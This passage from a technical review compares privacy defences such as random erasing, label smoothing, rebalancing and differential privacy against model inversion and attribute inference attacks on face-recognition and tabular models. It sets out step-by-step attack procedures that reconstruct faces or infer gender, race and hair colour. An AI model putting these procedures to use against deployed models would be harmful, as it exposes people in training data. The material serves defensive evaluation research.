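Until someone runs that test, operators can choose better by considering which data is likely to leak than by comparing scores. RAID leaves the original profiles in the operator's database, so it doesn't protect users if the ratings table leaks. SBO can protect them in that case, provided that the operator doesn't keep the original table alongside the altered one. If an operator shares embeddings with a business partner but keeps the profiles secure, there is better evidence for RAID and attribute unlearning, since researchers have tested both on embeddings.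 Both SBO and RAID need users' gender in order to hide it, so the operator has to collect and protect that information.

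## Image models: distorted training pictures compared with altered losses and networks

The recommender defences hide a chosen attribute, such as gender. Most defences for image models instead try to stop an attacker from reconstructing the faces in the training data. The target model is usually a face-recognition network in which each class is one person. The attacker picks a class and tries to produce a picture of that person.

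A reconstructed picture that closely resembles a person also reveals their attributes. In *Class Attribute Inference Attacks*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2023) ran a reconstruction attack on a face-recognition network and could tell every person's gender from the resulting pictures. When researchers test defences against reconstruction, they count an attack as failed if the picture shows the wrong person, even one with the right gender, hair colour and apparent race. A defence that does well in these tests may therefore still leak attributes.

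It is also harder for a defender to weaken the link between a person's identity and their gender or hair colour than the link between marital status and income. A face-recognition model has to learn what each person looks like, which includes both traits.

### Reconstructing a face

Most of the tests below use the Plug & Play Attack (PPA), which requires white-box access:

1. Take a generator, a network that turns lists of random numbers into realistic faces. It can come from public photographs of other people.
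2. Generate many faces, and keep those to which the target model gives the highest confidence score for the target person.
3. Adjust the numbers behind each face in small steps, following the target model's gradient, to raise that score.
4. Keep the faces whose scores stay high after random alterations to the picture.

Researchers score the attack with a second network, the evaluator, trained on the same private photographs. Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions that the evaluator classifies as the target person. On FaceScrub, which contains photographs of 530 celebrities, random guessing would be right about 0.2% of the time.

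### Erasing part of every picture

Random erasing is a data-side defence that blanks out part of each training picture. Computer-vision researchers already used it to help models recognise partly hidden objects. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Random Erasing vs. Model Inversion*, turned it into a privacy defence called MIDRE, which treats each picture as follows at every training step:

1. Choose at random what share of the picture to erase, from 10% up to a maximum set by the defender, such as 40%.
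2. Choose a random place for a square of that size. If the square would extend past the edge, choose again.
3. Fill the square with an average colour.
4. Train on the result in the usual way.

In a picture 224 pixels wide, a square covering 10% has sides of 71 pixels, and one covering 40% has sides of 142 pixels. The network and its loss stay the same, and users of the finished model submit intact pictures.

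Tran and colleagues compared three ways of hiding the same share of pixels from a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub to find out which part of the method matters. Each cell gives task accuracy, then attack accuracy.

| Share hidden | Square in a random place | Square in a fixed place | Whole pictures dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% / 87.1% | 97.7% / 87.1% | 97.7% / 87.1% |
| 10% | 97.9% / 79.8% | 96.1% / 85.3% | 97.3% / 87.8% |
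| 20% | 97.6% / 66.3% | 96.8% / 69.8% | 97.5% / 87.0% |
| 30% | 97.1% / 46.3% | 96.1% / 50.7% | 97.5% / 89.2% |
| 40% | 96.1% / 27.8% | 93.1% / 28.5% | 97.3% / 89.0% |
| 50% | 93.8% / 16.0% | 86.7% / 14.9% | 97.2% / 87.6% |

Erasing half of each picture weakened the attack about equally whether the erased square stayed in one place or moved at random on each pass through the data. Moving the square kept task accuracy seven percentage points higher, because a fixed square hides the same part of a picture in all 100 passes and the model never learns from that part.

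Even a randomly placed square can hide the same area every time if it is large. Unless the training also shifts or crops the pictures, a square that covers 40% of the picture always hides the middle 7%, and one that covers half always hides the middle 17%. MIDRE avoids this by varying the square's size, since a square smaller than a quarter of the picture can leave the middle visible.

Dropping whole pictures did not help. In each pass, the researchers left out a random selection of each person's photographs. Even when they left out half, the model trained on each intact photograph about 50 times over the 100 passes, which was enough to learn the face. When part of every picture is erased instead, the model never trains on a complete one. Tran and colleagues argue that it therefore learns less about the face as a whole, such as the distances between the eyes, nose and mouth, which an attacker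 needs to reconstruct the face.

They also compared the network's internal values for different pictures. By this measure, the reconstructions were closer to the erased training pictures than to intact photographs of the same people. Erasing one large square gave a better trade-off than erasing scattered pixels or several small patches.

Tran and colleagues report that random erasing can even improve task accuracy, but their evidence for this is weak. In their main comparison, an undefended ResNet-18 reached 94.2% and one trained with up to 40% of each picture erased reached 97.3%. But the undefended ResNet-18 in the table above reached 97.7%, which is 0.4 points higher than the defended network. For a different network trained on small pictures, 64 pixels wide, random erasing lowered accuracy from 86.9% to 79.9%.

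### Changing the loss or the network

The model-side rivals leave the pictures intact. Negative label smoothing changes the target that the network tries to match. Ordinary training asks for a probability of 1 for the right person and 0 for everyone else. With smoothing, the target for each of *C* classes becomes

(1 − α) × (1 for the right class, 0 for the others) + α / C.

A positive α softens the targets and discourages overconfidence, while negative smoothing sharpens them and encourages it. With 530 people and α = −0.05, the target is about 1.05 for the right person and slightly below zero for everyone else. No probability can reach 1.05, so training keeps pushing the network towards greater confidence. The resulting scores are a poor guide for an attacker trying to improve a face in small steps.

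BiDO (bilateral dependency optimisation) adds two terms to the loss. One penalises statistical dependence between the input picture and the network's hidden features. The other rewards dependence between those features and the label, to recover some of the accuracy lost to the first term.

The transfer-learning defence starts with a network already trained on public pictures. The trainer freezes the early layers and uses the private faces to adjust only the later ones, so fewer of the network's weights can store private information.

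Another defence removes a skip connection from the last stage of the network. A skip connection adds a layer's input directly to its output, which gives the gradient a short path through the network and makes deep networks easier to train. The attacker follows a gradient through the same path, so removing the connection makes the attack harder, but it can also reduce accuracy.

Tran and colleagues compared all of these on FaceScrub with a ResNet-101 network and the standard PPA attack:

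| Defence | Task accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 83.0% |
| BiDO | 90.3% | 67.1% |
| Skip connection removed | 92.4% | 58.7% |
| Negative label smoothing | 94.8% | 33.1% |
| Transfer learning | 90.1% | 31.8% |
| Random erasing, up to 40% | 98.0% | 43.6% |
| Random erasing, up to 80% | 95.2% | 15.5% |

Random erasing looks best here, and it also did well when compared with BiDO at the same task accuracy, 79.9% on the small pictures. One attack succeeded 81.8% of the time against the undefended model, 63.0% against BiDO and 43.1% against random erasing. The strongest attack in that test still succeeded 66.6% of the time against random erasing.

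Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) later got a different ranking in *Confidently Wrong*, where they trained ResNet-152 networks on FaceScrub and attacked them with PPA. Random erasing gave a task accuracy of 90.6% and an attack accuracy of 23.3%. Negative label smoothing did better on both, at 92.2% and 16.0%. The undefended network's task accuracy was 96.4%, so random erasing lowered it by almost six points instead of improving it.

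### Attacks that adapt to the defence

All of these figures come from attacks with fixed settings. Tran and colleagues also tried an adaptive attacker who erases random squares from the candidate faces during the search, but this lowered the attack's accuracy from 16.0% to 10.5%. An attacker would go back to the original method, so the test is weak evidence of how well the defense would withstand stronger attacks.

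*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) makes two simple changes to PPA. It replaces the loss, in one version with negative label smoothing, so that the push towards the target person doesn't fade as the confidence score approaches 1. It also makes the search steps ten times larger, which can carry the search past small obstacles that a defence creates. The table shows the paper's results for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, and the last column gives the best of the three attacks.

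| Defence | Task accuracy | Standard attack | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| Skip connection removed | 88.6% | 47.4% | 63.1% |
| Negative label smoothing | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| Transfer learning | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| Random erasing, up to 40% | 94.1% | 45.6% | 70.4% |

Negative label smoothing lost most of its apparent protection. Its designers had tested a different loss and a larger step size, but never both together. Random erasing also lost some protection, but still reduced the best attack's accuracy by 26 points while barely lowering task accuracy. It protected about as well as negative label smoothing, which lowered task accuracy by three points. Transfer learning protected best but lowered task accuracy by five points. Erasing more of each picture might protect as well as transfer learning, but Smith and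 colleagues did not test a higher maximum.

Random erasing lowers task accuracy more on some datasets than on others. On CelebA photographs of 1,000 people, it held the best attack to 25.8%, compared with 69.5% for the undefended model, but task accuracy fell from 84.5% to 75.6%. CelebA has only about 30 photographs per person in this setting, compared with about 70 in FaceScrub, so the model may have had too few to make up for the erased parts.

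Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation for why some defences resist a fixed attack. The attack starts with generated faces of strangers, which an ordinary model gives low scores for the target person. The score rises as the likeness improves, which guides the search. A model that makes near-certain predictions for strangers' faces gives a high score too early, and the search stalls.

Three of the defences make models overconfident about unknown faces. The average top confidence score for an unknown face was 0.42 without a defence, 0.60 with BiDO, 0.88 with random erasing and 0.90 with negative label smoothing. Zhang and colleagues trained models with eight versions of each defence, at similar task accuracy, and the models that were more confident about unknown faces were consistently harder to attack.

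They then softened a defended model's scores by raising the temperature. As the average confidence for strangers fell from 0.90 to 0.37, attack accuracy rose from 29% to 84%. Much of this protection therefore depends on the attacker not thinking to raise the temperature, which anyone with white-box access can do.

The false confidence also makes a model more likely to accept strangers, which task accuracy doesn't measure. This matters for a face-recognition lock, which should reject them. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known people, the undefended model accepted 19% of strangers, compared with 28% for random erasing and 98% for negative label smoothing.

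Zhang and colleagues instead recommend Mixup, which blends two training pictures and their labels in random proportions. On FaceScrub, it cut the standard attack's accuracy from 85.9% to 10.9%, lowered task accuracy by less than two points and made the model less confident about strangers. But Smith and colleagues found that against a model trained with a milder version of Mixup, their best attack succeeded 90.6% of the time, compared with 48.8% for the standard attack. Zhang and colleagues did not test their stronger version against an adaptive attack, so its advantage is uncertain.

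### Does the reconstruction look like the person?

The evaluator's results can also be misleading. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) collected reconstructions that did not look like the target person, and the usual evaluator still identified 89% of them as the target. As a control, the paper paired photographs of strangers with random names from FaceScrub, and the evaluator matched fewer than 1% of the photographs to their assigned names.

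Ho and colleagues explain this through adversarial examples, which are inputs containing patterns that a network responds to but that mean nothing to a person. An attack that maximises a model's score can produce such patterns by accident. The evaluator was trained on the same task and photographs as that model, so it often responds to the same patterns. Ho and colleagues propose using a general-purpose model that processes both images and text as the evaluator instead.

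Smith and colleagues scored each set of reconstructions with two evaluators. The second had undergone adversarial training, which makes a network rely less on invisible patterns. These are the scores for the standard attack on FaceScrub:

| Target model | Usual evaluator | Adversarially trained evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 49.4% |
| Skip connection removed | 47.4% | 47.0% |
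| Random erasing, up to 40% | 45.6% | 34.3% |
| Adversarially trained model | 43.0% | 90.1% |

By the second measure, BiDO and removing the skip connection gave no protection. Random erasing still helped, but by 12 points instead of 37. Neither evaluator is definitive, but a defence that works under only one of them is a poor choice.

Tran and colleagues showed people faces reconstructed from models protected by transfer learning and by random erasing, and asked which looked more like the real person. Of 1,590 votes, 537 went to transfer learning and 509 to random erasing. Another 522 votes are listed as "both" in the paper's table but as "neither" in its text, so it isn't clear how often people thought the faces from the protected models were good likenesses.

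### Inferring an attribute directly

The Class Attribute Inference Attack, which Struppek and colleagues designed, skips reconstruction and asks about the attribute itself. Like CSMIA, it tries every possible value and compares the model's scores. In a table this means changing one entry, but an attacker can't change one entry in a photograph, and doesn't have a photograph of the target person anyway. The attack uses edited pictures of other people instead:

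1. Take a public photograph of a stranger.
2. Use an image generator that follows written instructions to make one version for each value of the attribute, such as black, blond, brown and grey hair, while changing as little else as possible.
3. Check the versions with a separate classifier, and discard the whole set if any version doesn't clearly show the intended value.
4. Submit the versions to the target model and read its raw score for the target person on each.
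5. Credit the highest-scoring version with its lead over the second highest.
6. Repeat with other strangers, add up the credits, and choose the value with the largest total.

If one stranger scores 5.2 with brown hair, 5.0 with black and less with the other colours, brown gets a credit of 0.2, its lead over black. If a second stranger scores 6.0 with black hair and 5.7 with brown, black gets 0.3. After these two strangers, the attacker would guess "black". Using many strangers averages out accidental changes, such as grey hair also making a face look older.

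The attacker needs only black-box access to the raw scores, and 10 to 25 sets of edited pictures were enough for reliable guesses. On ResNet-101 networks trained on CelebA, the attack was right about 94% of the time for gender and for glasses, 84% for racial appearance (four groups), and 82% for hair colour (four colours). The researchers chose equal numbers of people with each value, so random guessing would score 50% for gender and glasses and 25% for the others. They also removed photographs that didn't match the person's usual appearance, such as those with dyed hair, which probably made the attack easier.

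Neither Tran and colleagues nor the two later studies ran this attack on models trained with random erasing or competing defences. There are reasons to doubt that these defences would stop it. Several work partly by stalling the attacker's search, which this attack doesn't use. Random erasing may hide the proportions of a face, but a half-erased photograph often still shows the person's gender and hair colour. A defender who cares about attributes should therefore run the attack directly rather than rely on reconstruction scores.

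### Why adversarial training leaks more

Some distortions of the training pictures increase the leak. Adversarial training aims to make a model harder to fool by training it on pictures with tiny changes chosen to confuse it as much as possible. Struppek and colleagues trained ResNet-101 networks this way on FaceScrub, changing each pixel by at most 4/255 of its range.

The attack's accuracy for gender rose from 93.08% to 96.62%, so its error rate fell by about half. Task accuracy fell from 94.9% to 88.1%. The leak also grew in models trained on uncropped photographs, even though their task accuracy fell from 78.8% to 55.2%, so a less accurate model is not necessarily more private.

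Struppek and colleagues base their explanation on two kinds of feature. Some are subtle pixel patterns that help identify a person but that a tiny change can destroy. Others, such as hair, glasses and face shape, survive such changes. Adversarial training makes the first kind unreliable, so the model relies more on the second, which includes the attributes an attacker wants. When the researchers measured which parts of a picture most influenced each network, they found that the adversarially trained one gave more weight to the eyes and hair, while the ordinary one gave more to general areas of skin.

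The reconstruction tests by Smith and colleagues support this, but only with the second evaluator, which was adversarially trained. It recognised the target about twice as often in reconstructions from the adversarially trained model as in those from the undefended model. With the usual evaluator, adversarial training appears to be a defence. Across the models they tested, those more robust to adversarial examples generally leaked more.

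Zhang and colleagues also tested the reverse, a model trained to be as easy to fool as possible. On FaceScrub, their best attack succeeded only 5.8% of the time, and task accuracy was 94.1%. But changing each pixel by at most 0.05% of its range cut the accuracy of a model trained this way to zero, while an undefended model still scored 84.7%.

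## Combining data-side and model-side defences

A defender who has changed the training data can also change how the model trains or what it returns. Two defences can protect people better than one, but the second can also undo the first, or lower accuracy without adding protection.

### When one defence undoes another

Defences can conflict even when they follow the common rule of thumb of acting at different stages, such as one before training and one after. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) tests a case in which the owner of a set of clothing pictures adds a white patch to 10% of them, so that the model learns to give a chosen answer for any picture with the patch. This watermark helps the owner recognise a stolen copy of the model. The owner then fine-tunes the model on clean pictures to defend against attackers who plant harmful patterns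 in training data. But the watermark is itself a planted pattern, so fine-tuning removes it. The model's rate of giving the chosen answer falls from 99.9% to 10.2%, about the same as for a model that never had a watermark.

A later defence can conflict with an earlier one in two ways. It can suppress the effect that the earlier one relies on, as here, or it can overwrite the earlier one's changes. Duddu and colleagues turned this into a method called Def\Con, which predicts conflicts without any training:

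1. Check whether both defences act at the same stage. If they do, they conflict when the later one changes the whole dataset or model, and otherwise they don't.
2. If they act at different stages, check whether the earlier one relies on a weakness of the model, such as its tendency to learn planted patterns. If it doesn't, Def\Con predicts no conflict.
3. If it does, check whether the later defence reduces that weakness. If so, they conflict.

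On 30 previously untested combinations, Def\Con's predictions had a balanced accuracy of 86%, against 36% for the simple rule of combining only defences from different stages. That rule missed every conflict and rejected six same-stage pairs that worked well. Def\Con initially scored 81%, but its score rose after the researchers adjusted one pair's settings until the two defences worked together, as Def\Con had predicted. Only seven pairs still conflicted after that, so missing one more conflict would have lowered Def\Con's score by about seven percentage points.

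Most of these combinations targeted other risks, such as stolen models, poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool a model. The only data-side defences among them were watermarks, because the methods for making training data private or fair had not worked on the two image datasets. Duddu and colleagues didn't measure attribute inference. Def\Con also doesn't predict the combined model's accuracy.

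For tables of personal records, almost any pairing of a data-side defence with a model-side one would pass Def\Con's check. Rebalancing, randomised response and synthetic records don't rely on a weakness of the model, so the check stops at step 2. But a later stage can still undo their changes. Suppose a defender uses BCorr, the rebalancing defence, to cut the correlation between marriage and income among 1,000 men from 0.4 to 0.1. This keeps 183 of the 350 married high earners and 183 of the 350 single low earners. A trainer who wants the model's probabilities to match the real population may then count each of these men 1.91 times. The weighted data again contain the equivalent of 350 men in each group, and the correlation returns to 0.4.

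Def\Con made one such mistake when it approved pruning, which removes parts of a trained network, after adversarial training, which makes a network harder to fool. On face pictures, the model correctly classified 37.4% of the images designed to fool it with adversarial training alone, but none after pruning.

A conflict can also go unnoticed because nobody knows what the first defence relies on. Random erasing and negative label smoothing protect faces partly by making a model overconfident about strangers. Tests by Zhang and colleagues showed that an operator who later raised the temperature to soften the model's scores could undo much of that protection.

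Even a correct prediction of "no conflict" means only that each defence still works against the risk it was designed for. Def\Con predicts no conflict when explanations are added to a differentially private model, because differentially private training doesn't rely on a weakness of the model. But explanations give an attacker a new way to infer attributes, and in tests by Allana and colleagues, differentially private training weakened fewer than half of the attacks that used explanations.

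### When two defences add up

Rounding hides only small confidence gaps, and rebalancing makes gaps smaller, so the two can work together. Suppose that, for each of the 1,000 men, changing "single" to "married" raises the model's score for a high income by 0.17 without changing the predicted label. CSMIA then infers that high earners are married and the rest are single, which is correct for 700 of the men.

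Rounding to one decimal place doesn't help on its own, because the 0.17 gap between the two scores is wider than the rounding step. Rebalancing to a correlation of 0.1 cuts the model's weight on marital status to about a quarter of what it was, which shrinks the gap to about 0.04. This doesn't help on its own either, because CSMIA needs only the order of the scores.

Together, the two defences hide the gap for most of the men. Rounding removes a gap of 0.04 with probability 1 − 0.04/0.1, or 60%. For example, 0.74 and 0.70 both round to 0.7, while 0.77 and 0.73 round to 0.8 and 0.7. The attacker has to guess at random for about 600 men and gets 300 right. For the other 400, the usual rule gives 280 correct guesses.

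| Defence | Gap before rounding | Men whose gap is visible | CSMIA is right about | Adaptive attacker is right about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 1,000 | 700 | 700 |
| Rounding only | 0.17 | 1,000 | 700 | 700 |
| Rebalancing only | 0.04 | 1,000 | 700 | 700 |
| Both | 0.04 | 400 | 580 | 700 |

The last column shows that this gain is fragile. Where there is a visible gap between the scores, an adaptive attacker notices that "married" goes with the higher score for a high income, and applies the same rule to everyone else. The attacker can also learn the rule by querying made-up records. The combination therefore stops only an attacker who doesn't already know the link between marriage and income and doesn't look for it.

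A stronger pairing would address both sources of the leak by rebalancing the data to weaken the link between marriage and income and using differentially private training to limit memorisation. Adding such training to rebalanced data might reduce accuracy only slightly on Census19, where it caused no loss by itself, but the loss would likely be larger on Texas-100X, where it lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points.

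### When the second defence adds only cost

Suppose instead that the defender trains on synthetic records from CART, the decision-tree generator, and adds differentially private training. The synthetic records keep the correlation of 0.4, so the attacker guesses correctly for 700 of the real men. Differential privacy hides the influence of each training record, but these records don't belong to real people. If the generator has copied little from individuals, there is almost no memorisation left to remove. The attacker still guesses correctly for 700 men, even if the added noise lowers the model's accuracy from 80% to 75%.

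The guarantee isn't useful for the real men either. It covers a change to only one synthetic record, but one man's record can influence many synthetic records through the generator. To protect real people this way, the defender should make the generator differentially private instead.

Kabir and colleagues' results for single defences suggest that BCorr and a fairness constraint would also pair poorly. On Census19, BCorr left a gap of only about two points between men and women in CSMIA's accuracy, while the constraint barely narrowed the gap and made the model much less accurate for women. Adding the constraint to BCorr could therefore narrow the gap by at most about two more points, and might cause a similar loss of accuracy for women.

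BCorr had also reduced the differences in error rates between the sexes, which the constraint targets. The largest difference fell from 0.067 to 0.042 on Census19 and from 0.033 to 0.017 on Texas-100X. The constraint by itself reduced it only to 0.022 on Texas-100X.

### Measured combinations on faces

Tran and colleagues provide the clearest measurements of a data-side and a model-side defence working together. They combined random erasing, which blanks out part of each training picture, with two changes to the training loss. Negative label smoothing pushes the network towards greater confidence, and BiDO limits how much the network's hidden features depend on the picture. They tested the defences against attacks that tried to reconstruct the faces of people in the training data.

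| Dataset | Defence | Task accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | None | 95.43% | 86.51% |
| FaceScrub | Negative label smoothing | 91.50% | 13.94% |
| FaceScrub | Random erasing | 95.47% | 15.97% |
| FaceScrub | Both | 93.69% | 3.75% |
| CelebA | None | 86.90% | 81.80% |
| CelebA | BiDO | 79.85% | 63.00% |
| CelebA | Random erasing | 79.85% | 43.07% |
| CelebA | Both | 82.15% | 39.00% |

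If two defences act independently, each should cut the attack's success by the same proportion whether or not the other is present. On FaceScrub, label smoothing alone leaves 16% of the attack's original success and erasing alone leaves 18%. Together they should leave about 3%, which is an attack accuracy of 2.6%. The measured accuracy of 3.75% is close to that, so the two defences acted almost independently against this attack.

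BiDO added less. The same calculation predicts an attack accuracy of 33%, but the measured figure was 39%, only four points better than erasing alone. The attack's accuracy varied by one to two points in each case. One possible reason for the smaller gain is that both defences limit how much of each picture the network encodes.

The combined CelebA model was also more accurate than the model with either defence alone, which is surprising because each defence on its own had lowered accuracy by seven points. The researchers may have used milder settings for the combination, so the table may not show the effect of adding one defence to the other with their settings unchanged.

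Other results from the same CelebA test allow a rough comparison at similar task accuracy. When Tran and colleagues erased rectangles instead of squares, task accuracy was 81.3% or 81.7%, depending on the shape, and the attack succeeded 49% or 52% of the time. The combination with BiDO limited the attack to 39%, with slightly higher task accuracy. The data-side defence alone came close when the erased squares were filled with pixels estimated from the rest of the picture instead of a plain colour. This lowered the attack's accuracy to 38.7%, with a task accuracy of 80.4%.

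A more serious weakness of the FaceScrub result is that the attack was not adaptive. Tran and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the erasing, but only against erasing alone. Both defences rely partly on overconfidence about strangers, so a single change to the attack might weaken both at once. Smith and colleagues later made such a change, and their best attack succeeded about 70% of the time against each defence separately, compared with 97% against no defence. Even if the two defences acted independently against that attack, it would succeed about 50% of the time, far above 3.75%. This estimate is rough because the later test used milder erasing.

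### A combined defence on tabular data

Tables of personal records are closer to the usual targets of attribute inference. Vijayan, Gururajan and Chan (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Defense Mechanisms Against Model Inversion Attacks*, set out to assess a system that combines five defences for such data: differential privacy, federated learning, noise on sensitive features, encryption, and a vote among several models. They report results for only one combination, differential privacy with federated learning. In federated learning, several parties train a shared model on their own records and exchange only model updates. The researchers simulated five parties and 50 rounds of updates.

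Their attacker trains a neural network to predict a sensitive attribute from the target model's outputs. The table shows the attack's accuracy.

| Dataset | No defence | Differential privacy | Differential privacy and federated learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87.2% | 49.8% | 50.0% or 55.3% |
| General Social Survey | 86.7% | 57.4% | 56.5% |
| FiveThirtyEight survey | 74.6% | 58.7% | 60.2% |

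Adding federated learning made almost no difference on the social survey and seems to have helped the attacker slightly on the FiveThirtyEight data. On Adult, it lowered the model's own accuracy from 79.0% to 77.1%. The paper gives two different attack results for this combination on Adult, and it doesn't report federated learning alone, so readers can't tell what each part contributes.

The drop from 87.2% to about 50% is also open to doubt. Vijayan and colleagues report almost the same drop for encrypting the data and the model's parameters in storage and in transit. Such encryption doesn't change the model's answers, so it shouldn't stop an attacker who uses only those answers. Something else in the experiment probably caused at least part of the drop.

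The drop in the attack's accuracy may come from how the researchers tested it. Against the combined defence, the attack had an accuracy of 0.5 and an F1 score of 0.333. An attacker would get the same scores by giving one answer for everybody when the two attribute values are equally common. In the original Adult data, about 85% of people are white, so this strategy would be right about race 85% of the time, nearly matching the attack on the undefended model. If the researchers used the original mix of people to test the attack without the defence and a balanced mix to test it with the defence, most of the apparent protection would come from that change.

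The paper has no imputation baseline that could settle the matter. The sensitive attribute also differs between parts of the paper. For Adult, it is income in the data description but race in the results.

Federated learning changes where training takes place but leaves the records unchanged. Both parts of the combination are therefore changes to training, so it also doesn't pair a data-side defence with a model-side one.

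### The missing test

No study discussed here has tested a data-side defence and a model-side defence both separately and together against attribute inference. Allana and colleagues came closest. They tested synthetic training data, differentially private training and noisy explanations against the same attack, but deliberately introduced only one defence at a time.

Their models also differed too much in accuracy for a fair comparison. On Adult, the differentially private models were right at most 76.1% of the time, while always predicting "low income" would be right 75.9% of the time. On hospital readmissions, where the two outcomes were equally common, these models were right about 50% of the time. They had learned almost nothing, so we can learn little from attacks on them about differentially private models that are accurate enough to be useful.

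Kabir and colleagues also tested rebalancing, mutual information regularisation and a fairness constraint one at a time. VESL, a later defence, combines data-side and model-side methods by duplicating records and then averaging several networks, but its results don't show how much each part contributes.

A test that would settle the question needs four versions of the same model:

1. Pick one defence of each kind, such as BCorr and an adversarial head that targets marital status.
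2. Train models with neither defence, with the data-side one only, with the model-side one only, and with both. Repeat each several times, because training is partly random.
3. Adjust the strength of the defences until all four versions are equally accurate on new records. For the version with no defence, use a smaller network or stop training early. This shows whether a defence protects people better than a model that has simply learned less.
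4. Attack every version with CSMIA, LOMIA and the neuron attack. Let the attacker know the defence, practise on models trained the same way, and reverse guesses that are usually wrong.
5. Score the attacks on everyone in the original data, including people whose records BCorr discarded. Report each group separately, next to the imputation baseline for that group.

Write A₀ for the best attack's accuracy with no defence, A_D and A_M for its accuracy with the data-side or model-side defence alone, and A_DM for its accuracy with both. The interaction between the defences is

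(A_D + A_M) − (A₀ + A_DM).

The interaction between the two defences is zero if their effects add up exactly, positive if together they protect more than that sum, and negative if they overlap or conflict. Suppose that in the most exposed group the imputation baseline is 66%, and the attack's accuracy is 78% with no defence (A₀), 74% with only the data-side defence (A_D) and 73% with only the model-side defence (A_M). Separately, the defences lower the attack's accuracy by four and five points.

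| Accuracy with both defences | Interaction | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 0 | The effects add up |
| 73% | −4 | The data-side defence adds nothing to the model-side one |
| 76% | −7 | One defence partly undoes the other |

Because the baseline is 66%, even a perfect combination could lower the attack's accuracy by only 12 points. Two strong defences can therefore have a negative interaction just because one leaves little for the other to remove. Comparing A_DM with the lower of A_D and A_M is more useful for choosing a defence. If the combination isn't clearly better at equal task accuracy, the simpler defence is the better choice.

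The groups must be large enough to show such differences. With 1,000 people in each group, chance typically shifts the difference between two attack accuracies near 70% by about two points. With 5,000 people, the shift is about 0.9 points, so a difference of three or four points would be easy to distinguish from chance. Census19 has about a million records, enough for groups of this size. Kabir and colleagues have published their code and trained models, and their default network has only three small hidden layers, so the test wouldn't need much computing power.
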